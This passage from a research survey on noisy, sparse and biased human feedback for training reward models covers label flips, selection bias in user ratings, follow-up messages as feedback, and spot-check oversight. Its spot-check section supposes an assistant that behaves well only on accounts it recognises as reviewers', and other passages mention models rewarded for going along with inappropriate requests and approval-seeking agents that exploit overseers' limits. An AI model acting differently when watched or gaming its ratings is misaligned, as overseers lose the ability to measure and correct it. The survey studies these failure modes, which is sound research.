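Newer models show a similar pattern. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped labels in public datasets, in addition to any existing errors. Each reward model picked the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 judged whether that pick beat the starting model's default answer. For a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, the picks won 80.0% of the time with the original labels, 78.3% with 20% flipped and 69.7% with 40% flipped. For the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the figures were 63.4%, 55.5% and 43.9%, so with 40% flipped its picks were generally worse than the default.

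Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred, but this can miss much of the damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that swapping 10% of the labels lowered this accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in a small reward model. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive. It halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion.

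The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose accurate raters would prefer an answer 90% of the time. If a fifth of the labels flip, its recorded win rate drops to 74%. It still wins, so the accuracy check shows no change, but its score advantage falls from 2.2 to 1.05. During reinforcement learning, halving the advantage has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$, but this also strengthens the effect of any other errors in the scores.

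Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but their scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The scores partly tracked answer length, and a developer who watched only the scores would have wrongly concluded that the answers were improving.

Noise percentages aren't always comparable between studies, because some reverse labels and others replace them with random ones. A random label is sometimes right by chance, so if there are only two options, 50% random labels amount to 25% reversed ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used random labels. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random and 75.7% with half of them random.

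Researchers can measure the effect of errors more precisely on tasks that a program can check, because they know which answers are correct. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and randomly reversed some of the test results. The final score stayed within one point of training without reversals when up to 20% of results were reversed, and within about two points at 30%. The score dropped substantially once 40% were reversed. The runs varied enough that the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

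Two other studies differ on whether moderate noise is safe. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most combinations of model and subject performed close to the level of clean training with up to 30% wrong answers. Some tolerated 70%, while others deteriorated at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses at 20 to 30% and no safe threshold. The findings conflict less than the second paper's title suggests, since a loss of two points is measurable but still leaves performance close to that of clean training.

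Errors in human labels may harm training more than these results suggest. Plesner and colleagues generated new errors each time training returned to a problem, so the errors could cancel out, whereas a wrong label in a human dataset stays wrong every time training reuses it.

### Errors with a pattern do more damage

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared flipping preference labels at random with flipping them to favour shorter answers. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and tested how often it ranked new pairs correctly. Flipping 40% of the labels at random lowered its accuracy from 63.3% to 57.0%. Flipping 10% in favour of shorter answers lowered it to 51.7%, close to guessing. At higher rates of length-based flipping, accuracy moved between 52.0% and 54.3%, so the exact figures are noisy, but all were below the result for 40% random flips.

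Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters but its type doesn't. They tested purely random flips, errors concentrated on close calls, and random disturbances to the scores. None of these favoured a feature such as length, so the model had no false rule to learn. Raters who like confidence or flattery do give the model a false rule to learn.

Errors on close calls can be harder to absorb. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps or those with the smallest. Swapping the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping the closest ones nearly destroyed it. People presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but a rater who can't separate two answers should still label about half of such pairs correctly, whereas Wu reversed every one. When Gao and colleagues simulated that kind of uncertainty, it did no more harm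 than random flipping.

### One rater or three?

A developer with a fixed budget can pay three people to judge the same pair of replies or pay each of them to judge a different pair. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how much agreement between annotators matters. Three annotators independently chose the more engaging of two replies. The team trained reward models on different selections of these labels, then tested them on one randomly chosen label per pair and on the pairs where all three annotators agreed. The table shows accuracy for the reward models that score each reply separately.

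| Training labels | Tested on one random label | Tested on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Single labels trained the reward model about as well as unanimous ones. One reason may be that requiring agreement removes pairs, so the cleaner dataset was also smaller. A second kind of reward model, which reads both replies together, gave similar results.

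Single labels worked much less well for testing than for training. Training improved accuracy on unanimous pairs by about four points, but the improvement was barely visible when measured against single labels. Part of the reason is that wrong test labels shrink the measured gain. If a quarter of them are wrong, a four-point gain shows up as two points, which random variation can easily hide. Pairs that divide annotators may also have no right answer to learn. A developer can therefore save money by using single labels for training and spend it on repeated judgments for testing.

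However, the same pool of annotators supplied both the training labels and the test, so the experiment couldn't detect a preference they all shared. Nie and colleagues also warn that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

### Using comparisons to repair examples

In most of these experiments, only the approval labels are unreliable. On tasks that people find difficult, the example answers that developers use for instruction tuning will contain mistakes too. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, simulated this by having a small language model write the examples and judge the comparisons used to train a larger one. The tasks were maths problems, database queries and safe instruction-following.

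The larger model learned from the flawed examples and still outperformed the model that wrote them. But further training with DPO on the small model's comparisons added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger model worse. DPO did help on the maths task when the researchers replaced the small model's comparisons with those of a perfect judge.

The larger model learned the judge's mistakes when the KL penalty was low, but a high penalty kept it too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors in the examples. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a stronger penalty generally failed to protect against flipped labels.

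Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to edit the examples instead. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats five steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat the mistakes in those examples.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
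4. Replace existing answers where the judge prefers the new one, starting with the most confident judgments and changing at most 15% of the examples per round.
5. Train a fresh model on the revised examples.

If the judge picks the better answer more than half the time, the examples should improve on average. A wrong judgment puts one worse answer into the examples, whereas in preference training it also pushes the model further in the wrong direction. Refinement outperformed DPO in all four simulated settings. Replacing examples without consulting the judge made the model worse, so even unreliable comparisons helped.

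The team then tried the method with people under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker described "random forest", a machine-learning technique, as a natural forest missing from maps. Another worker replaced that answer with a model's correct explanation. Refinement again improved the model more than DPO did over two rounds.

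But the human trial's results resembled the simulations with a reliable judge, which suggests that the workers compared answers fairly accurately despite the time limit. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the effect of bad raters. The study also tested only DPO, and standard RLHF with a separate reward model might tolerate rater error better. Refinement does not protect against a judge who consistently prefers worse answers, because it would gradually fill the examples with those answers.

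### Correcting for known mistakes

A developer who knows the flip rates can undo their effect by rearranging the formula:

$$P(\text{truly good}) = \frac{P(\text{marked good}) - \nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

For the confident answer, this gives $(0.705-0.60)/0.35 = 0.3$, and for the careful one $(0.62-0.10)/0.65 = 0.8$, which restores the correct order. But we can't infer the flip rates from approval rates alone. An approval rate of 70.5% could come from raters who never err when 70.5% of answers are good, or from raters who err a quarter of the time in both directions when 91% are good. Every correction therefore requires either an assumption about the raters or information from another source.

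Advise, a method from 2013 for training agents in simple environments, assumes that feedback is correct with a fixed probability $C$, so that $\mu = \nu = 1-C$. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe how it works. A trainer marks the agent's actions right or wrong. For each action in each situation, the agent subtracts the number of "wrong" marks from the number of "right" marks to get $\Delta$. The probability that the action is correct is then

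$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$, a lead of one "right" mark gives a probability of 80%, a lead of two gives 94%, and three gives 98%. If the marks cancel out, the probability is 50%. Zhang and colleagues report that Advise outperformed other methods on simulated feedback, and that later work confirmed it could learn from human trainers.

The weak point is the value of $C$. If the trainer is right only 55% of the time, a lead of three marks justifies 65% confidence, not 98%. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), eight simulated trainers with accuracies from 20% to 90% taught an agent to play a tiny version of Pac-Man. The agent did much better when it estimated each trainer's accuracy than when it assumed 80% for everyone. Once the agent knew to reverse the marks, a trainer who was always wrong was as useful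 as one who was always right. The agent could also learn from the game's score, which a chat assistant doesn't have.

For comparisons, Wang and colleagues developed a correction that needs only an upper limit on the flip rate, $\hat\eta$, which must be below one half. An earlier method, rDPO, requires the rate itself. If $d$ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the corrected loss is

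$$L = -\log \frac{e^{d} + a}{e^{d} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\hat\eta}{1-\hat\eta}$$

When $a = 0$, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which changes the reward model most when a label strongly contradicts its current scores. Many of those labels are wrong. When $a$ is above zero, training mostly ignores such strongly contradicting labels. On Reddit summaries with 40% of the labels flipped, this correction raised the Llama model's win rate from 69.1% to 77.5%.

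The correction assumes that one answer in every pair is truly better, so when people's tastes differ, it treats the minority's preferences as errors. It also assumes that no pair gets the wrong label more than half the time, which rules out cases where most raters prefer a weak answer because it sounds confident. Methods of this kind can backfire when errors have a pattern. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO once at least 20% of the labels favoured shorter answers.

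It helps to know where raters are likely to be wrong. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes a version of the Bradley-Terry model that accounts for how reliable an annotator's judgment should be. In a test where annotators were likely to make mistakes, this version produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels, which might come from experts or repeated annotation, to train a small network that estimates the flip rates $\mu$ and $\nu$ separately for each prompt and response. The method then converts each rater's mark into a corrected label, using the rearranged formula with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. For the confident answer, approval becomes $(1-0.60)/0.35 = 1.14$ and disapproval becomes $(0-0.60)/0.35 = -1.71$. Disapproval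 counts heavily because it has to offset the undeserved approvals that raters give to most bad answers of this kind. Averaged over the 70.5% who approve and the 29.5% who don't, the corrected label is 0.3, the true share of good answers.

To check its guesses, the network compares the corrected labels with the trusted ones. It looks for the cheapest way to match the two sets, where a match costs more if the labels differ or the prompts and responses are dissimilar. Training adjusts the flip rates to lower the total cost. The reward model then learns from a corrected loss. Writing $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ for its ordinary loss if the true label is good or bad, the corrected losses are

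$$\text{marked good: } \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu} \qquad \text{marked bad: } \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If the estimated error rates are right, the corrected losses average out to the loss that the true labels would have given. This requires $\mu + \nu$ to be below 1 for every response. As the sum approaches 1, the corrections become huge, and small mistakes in the estimated rates can cause large errors.

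Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They set aside 5% of the training labels as trusted and flipped each of the rest with a probability that varied by response. The table shows $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
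| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the strongest rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the flip rates vary between responses accounted for most of the gain on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a little under half on HelpSteer. Several rivals had smaller average absolute errors than CleanRM, but its reward models produced safer assistants. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 8B scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.665 without correction and 0.749 with TrainRef. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.522 to 0.696.

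The researchers generated the flips with a reward model, so the error rates followed a pattern that another model could plausibly learn. Human mistakes may be less predictable. The trusted labels were also correct by construction. If the experts who supply them are swayed by the same confident tone as ordinary raters, CleanRM will treat their mistakes as correct. A developer can get dependable labels for arithmetic or code, but it is much less clear who could provide them for advice about a family quarrel.

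## Who gives feedback, and what does silence mean?

Methods such as CleanRM correct the ratings that people give, but most responses in a consumer product never get a rating. One user copies a recipe and cooks a good dinner, another closes the app in annoyance, and a third would have clicked thumbs-up but never noticed the button. All three appear as a 0 in Han and colleagues' data.

Any harm from missing reactions depends on why they are missing. If every satisfied user were equally likely to react, silence would shrink all approval rates by the same factor, and the better answer would still have the higher rate. But if some answers draw reactions more readily than others, the reaction rate reflects both satisfaction and propensity, the probability that a response gets feedback at all. This distortion is called selection bias.

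### How many people react

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in the sample wrote to it about 36,000 times and rated about 200 of its replies (0.6%) with a thumbs button. Only 2% of conversations contained a rating. On Meta's chatbot, users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages.

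People give far more feedback when somebody asks them to. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked participants for feedback and received it 96 times over 111 conversations. Most product users aren't asked, and rating a reply interrupts their work.

The few who do react aren't a random sample. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation* (2024). Daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used other AI tools before were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had given no feedback, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could. The researchers sought out people who give feedback, and most respondents were men and under 35, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in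 general.

More than half of the respondents who gave thumbs ratings said they did so about half the time or more when they used ChatGPT. A few such people can supply a large share of the ratings. If one user in a hundred rated half of their conversations and everyone else rated one conversation in a hundred, the frequent raters would supply about a third of the ratings.

Changes in who gives feedback can also look like changes in the assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, these signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant had changed or different people had started rating it. They also caution that very good and very bad interactions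 may be overrepresented in the rated data. Conversations with these signs had above-average thumbs-up rates, so the problem wasn't visible in the ratings.

### A question against a farewell

Suppose an assistant gets a vague request. It can ask a clarifying question, which satisfies 80% of users, or it can guess at an answer and end with a warm farewell, which satisfies 60%. People seldom put a heart on a question because they are busy answering it, so only 0.05% of the satisfied users react. The farewell gets a heart from 0.3% of the users it satisfies. If dissatisfied users never give hearts, the observed rates are

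$$\text{question: } 0.80 \times 0.0005 = 0.04\% \qquad \text{farewell: } 0.60 \times 0.003 = 0.18\%$$

The farewell is the worse response, but it collects 4.5 times as many hearts as the question. A reward model that treats silence as disapproval will learn these rates and score the farewell 1.5 points higher. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response, the ideal policy with $\beta = 1$ would write the farewell 4.5 times as often as the question. With scores based on true satisfaction, it would write the question 2.7 times as often as the farewell.

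A much smaller than sixfold difference in how likely satisfied users are to react can cause this. The question satisfies only a third more people than the farewell, so the farewell gets more approval if its satisfied users are more than a third likelier to react than the question's.

A developer who knows the propensities can divide by them:

$$\text{question: } \frac{0.0004}{0.0005} = 80\% \qquad \text{farewell: } \frac{0.0018}{0.003} = 60\%$$

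Inverse propensity weighting counts each heart on a question as 2,000 satisfied users and each heart on a farewell as about 333. The arithmetic is the same as the correction for known flip rates, because treating silence as disapproval marks 99.95% of the satisfying questions and 99.7% of the satisfying farewells as bad.

Small errors in the propensities undo the correction. If the developer believes that 0.07% of satisfied users react to the question, when the true figure is 0.05%, the question's estimated satisfaction falls to 57% and the farewell again appears better. If the developer believes the figure is 0.03%, the estimate is 133%, which is impossible.

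Even exact propensities cause problems when they are close to zero, because each heart then has a very large weight. Ten thousand clarifying questions would receive four hearts on average. Two hearts would put estimated satisfaction at 40%, and six would put it at 120%. To estimate satisfaction with the question to a standard error of five percentage points, the developer would have to show it about 640,000 times. If every user answered, 64 times would be enough. Capping the weights makes the estimates steadier but reintroduces some of the bias. If the people who like a certain kind of answer never react to it, reweighting can't account for their approval.

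### Estimating satisfaction and propensity together

Products don't record propensity, the chance that a satisfied user leaves a heart. If 0.04% of responses get a heart, satisfaction could be 80% with a propensity of 0.05%, or 40% with a propensity of 0.1%. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) introduces ImplicitRM, a method that tries to estimate satisfaction and propensity together.

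Their running example of a reaction is copying a response, which they assume a user does only if satisfied with it and inclined to copy. An uncopied response is ambiguous because the user may have been satisfied but not inclined to copy, inclined to copy good answers but dissatisfied with this one, or neither. The data therefore include responses known to have satisfied the user, but none known to have failed to. The inclination to copy also varies with the type of response, since people often copy answers to factual questions and rarely copy casual conversation.

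ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates the probability $s$ that the response satisfies the user and serves as the reward model. The other estimates the propensity $p$. If the user copied the response, the satisfaction label is 1. If not, the label is the probability that the user was satisfied anyway:

$$w = P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{no reaction}) = \frac{s(1-p)}{1-sp}$$

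The method then trains the reward model with the usual binary cross-entropy loss, using this fraction as the label instead of 0. It trains the propensity network the same way, with $s$ and $p$ swapped. After each update, it recalculates the labels from the new estimates.

With $s = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$, silence lowers the estimated chance of satisfaction from 80% to 67%. With the clarifying question's propensity of 0.05%, silence lowers it only to 79.99%, so silence carries almost no information and the label is nearly identical to the network's existing estimate.

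Wang and colleagues prove that their loss, like CleanRM's, is correct on average if the estimated probabilities are right. The proof also assumes that, for a given prompt and response, a user's inclination to react doesn't depend on whether they are satisfied. That assumption fails if easily pleased people also click the most. The method also doesn't account for accidental clicks.

The equations treat $s$ and $p$ identically. If the networks exchanged their outputs, the predicted reaction rate $s \times p$ would be the same and the model would fit the data equally well. A developer therefore can't tell from reactions alone which network has learned satisfaction, and would need outside evidence, such as a direct survey of a random sample of users.

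The team tested the method on the same three datasets as CleanRM. They kept the marks on some of the good responses and treated everything else as silence. The table again gives $R^2$ for predictions of the true labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as disapproval | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
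| Best rival on each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain propensity weighting barely helped on UltraFeedback and did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets, and its reward models also produced safer assistants. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.926 on HarmBench after reinforcement learning with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.838 when silence counted as disapproval.

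The simulation was a much easier setting than a real product. In tests that varied the share of good responses that got a mark, it ranged from 10% to 90%, while real users react to fewer than one response in a hundred. The chance of a mark also depended only on whether a response was good, so the tests didn't cover cases like the question and the farewell, where two satisfying responses draw reactions at different rates. The results are good evidence that silence shouldn't count as disapproval, but weak evidence that the method can correct for selection bias in a chat product.

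### Reading the next message

Users who ignore the buttons often say what they think in their next message. In *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) proposed collecting these remarks for training. They looked for praise and for four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting an error, and asking for something the answer should have included. In 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models, they found 101 such remarks, only nine of them praise.

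They then had a language model search the whole collection. On the conversations they had marked by hand, it found 58% of the remarks, and 43% of what it extracted was correct. The search yielded about 174,000 examples, with roughly 15 complaints for every instance of praise. The researchers trained three small models on the replies that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69 to 82% of comparisons. The original models had no chat training, so some of that gain may come from simply learning how to reply.

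Follow-up messages contain far more feedback than thumbs buttons collect, though estimates depend on what counts as feedback. Nam and colleagues used a language model to analyze Google's logs and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of developers' messages, 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, as 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. A later version of *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) reports feedback in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations.

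Selection bias remains, because a user may get a good answer and leave without writing a follow-up. About a third of the conversations in Google's logs ended after a single message from the developer. Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones, so a large share of the signal comes from long, frustrating conversations. A change of subject is as ambiguous as silence, since the user may have been satisfied or given up.

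Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that the prompts that led to praised responses were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users praised the model for going along with inappropriate requests.

Complaints can mislead because users also object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues looked for such complaints and corrected about 572 labels (0.3%) in a dataset of 186,000. When these systematic errors were left in, their smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on harmless prompts that call for a helpful answer rose from 72% to 97%, so it had apparently learned to score refusals low even when they were correct. With the correction, the larger of their two models matched or beat several conventional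 reward models on some tests, although it trailed them on RewardBench. Datasets of the same size gave better results when they came from ten times as many users.

### Does training on follow-ups help?

Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used KTO to train models towards praised responses and away from criticised ones. After training on data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the small model Vicuna-7B still scored 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. Its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Another model, Mistral-7B, improved on some tests.

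The team also used the content of the complaints by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised WildChat answers, either with the user's complaint or from the original request alone. Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench after training on the rewrites that used the complaint (6.86 against 6.38) but lower on WildBench (23.4 against 28.0). Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unstated wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

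Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting messages into praise and complaint. They show the model the user's next message $o$ and measure how this changes the probability of each word or word piece $y_i$ in its original reply to conversation $x$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Training makes a word more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence, and repeats the instruction. The method then penalises the extra words. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing, which is sensible because the reaction is uninformative.

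The gains were modest. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, Qwen3 8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% after training on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7% and slightly lowered performance on hard maths and coding prompts. The method worked best with models that could interpret the follow-ups well, which may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' older models benefited less. The method can't distinguish an honest correction from a user's attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour. A single message can also mix a correction, a personal preference and a new request, and *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) argues that training has to separate them.

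Politeness can damage training more than noise does. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models do tasks for simulated users and trained them every night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased those users. In an online shopping task, a separate model judged the users' reactions. Some users gave up with a remark such as "thank you so much for trying to help me!", which the judge classified as success. In three of five runs, the model was trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell almost to zero and never recovered.

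Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8% with the earlier version. With this judge, four of five runs stayed close for two weeks to those trained on the true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, leaving about two usable examples a day. By day 60 these runs had lost most of their gains, and the study couldn't establish why.

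Interpreting users' reactions more accurately doesn't help when users don't know whether the task succeeded. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the company's database. The judge understood them correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. It also fell, to 13%, when the model trained only on real successes, so mistaken thanks may not account for all of the decline.

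## How far can a few judgments be stretched?

Suppose a company can get accurate judgments, from people who know whether the task succeeded, but can only afford them for one response in a hundred. The simplest approach is to choose those responses at random and scale up the results. If a rater judges each response with probability $p$, training can record the reward $r$ divided by $p$ for a judged response and zero for any other. At $p = 1\%$, a response worth 1 counts as 100 if a rater checks it and as 0 if nobody does, so the average comes out right:

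$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recorded reward}] = p \cdot \frac{r}{p} + (1-p) \cdot 0 = r$$

This is inverse propensity weighting again, but here the developer sets the propensity and so knows it exactly.

The recorded rewards are much noisier than the real ones, though. Their variance is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{p} - \big(\mathbb{E}[r]\big)^2$$

If the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25 when raters judge every response and 49.75 when they judge 1%. The developer then needs 199 times as many responses to measure average quality equally well, but only about twice as many judgments, because raters judge just 1% of the responses. A popular assistant produces enough responses to make spot checks a practical way to measure its average quality. Spot checks are much worse at finding rare failures. If one response in 10,000 is dangerous, raters who check 1% will see about one dangerous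 response for every million the assistant produces.

Spot checks give the right average only if they sample responses at random. Thumbs ratings aren't a random sample, because users decide what to rate. The assistant must also behave the same way whether or not a rater is checking. Suppose reviewers use accounts that look different from ordinary ones, and the assistant answers well 90% of the time on those accounts and 50% of the time elsewhere. Reviewers will measure 90%, and dividing by $p$ won't correct the error.

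Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments, described a way to meet both conditions in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The developer decides whether to label a case only after the system has acted, using randomness that the system can't predict. Any case might then become a training case, so a system that behaves well on the labelled cases must also behave well on the others. Christiano expected less demanding precautions to be enough in most situations, and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator. The guarantee covers the system's overall behaviour, so a bad action that nobody checks can still cause harm.

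### Filling the gaps with predictions

Much of the noise in spot checks comes from recording a zero for every unjudged response. A developer can record a reward model's prediction $\hat r$ instead, and use the judgments to correct it:

$$\text{judged: } \hat r + \frac{r - \hat r}{p} \qquad \text{not judged: } \hat r$$

The average is still right, however bad the predictions are, and the variance falls as they improve:

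$$\text{Var}(r) + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\hat r)^2\big]$$

In the example above, predicting 0.5 for every response halves the variance to 25. A reward model that sorts the responses into two halves, one where each response has a 90% chance of being good and one where each has a 10% chance, reduces the variance to about 9.

Standard RLHF drops the correction and trains on $\hat r$ alone. This removes the extra noise that missing judgments cause, but the reward model's errors stay in the reward. Christiano and colleagues still trained agents successfully this way in simulated robotics and many Atari games, with judgments on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour.

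Christiano calls the general problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An agent has to do well in every episode but sees its reward in only some of them, which may be a random selection or the ones where it asks for feedback. An ordinary learning algorithm could ignore the unlabelled episodes, but it would learn slowly. The challenge is to learn from those episodes too, since they still show what kinds of situations come up and what each action leads to.

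An early experiment suggested that unlabelled experience can help. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) gave agents rewards in a limited set of settings and none in a wider set. Their method treated the agent's own behaviour in the rewarded settings as a demonstration of the task, and inferred from it what the agent should aim for in the others. This worked better than training a model to predict the reward directly.

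### Acting on predicted approval

Christiano has also proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer only needs to rate a few actions, because the agent predicts the other ratings. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes one such system. Before each action, it has a very small chance of consulting a person, and otherwise it does what it expects that person would have told it to do. Because it rarely consults anyone, one person can oversee many decisions, even though people's time is expensive and they answer slowly.

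An agent of this kind takes the actions its overseer would approve of, rather than pursuing the result the overseer wants. In chess, it plays the moves the overseer would consider good, even if other moves are more likely to win. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

In return, Christiano argues, approval-directed agents fail more gently. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent will be half-hearted, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users. Approval-directed agents also have less reason to manipulate the ratings. Suppose one action would make the overseer raise every rating by 0.2, but the overseer always rates a second action 0.1 higher than the first. The agent takes the second action, because raising every rating equally doesn't change which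 action is rated highest.

The argument about apathy works better for careless ratings than for systematic error. If an overseer mistakes confidence for competence, the agent will learn to be confident rather than apathetic. Christiano acknowledges that an agent maximising approval might find actions that the overseer rates highly only because they are hard to understand. Asking the overseer to approve the agent's internal reasoning as well might reduce this risk, but it would give the overseer even more to judge.

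Sparse feedback also has to convey how bad a mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. For the agent to prefer a detour on this scale, the overseer would have to rate even an unnecessary detour about 0.99. Neither a thumbs button nor a choice between two answers can express that, because both record a small inconvenience and a disaster the same way.

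### When the supervisor leaves

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the agent sees every reward. Researchers at the University of Alberta dropped this assumption in a framework called the monitored Markov decision process. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a human supervisor who provides the rewards and then leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

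An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward $r^E$ or a blank, written $\bot$. The agent's aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\big(r^{E}_t + r^{M}_t\big)\right]$$

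where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $r^M$ is the monitor's own reward, which is negative if observation has a cost. The sum includes $r^E$ even on the steps where the agent sees only a blank.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a small example to show why this makes learning harder. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor. There is a small coin at the left end, a large coin at the right end, and a button that lets the agent see what the coins are worth. The agent loses points for using the button, so the best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing it. But an agent that never presses the button can't learn which coin is larger.

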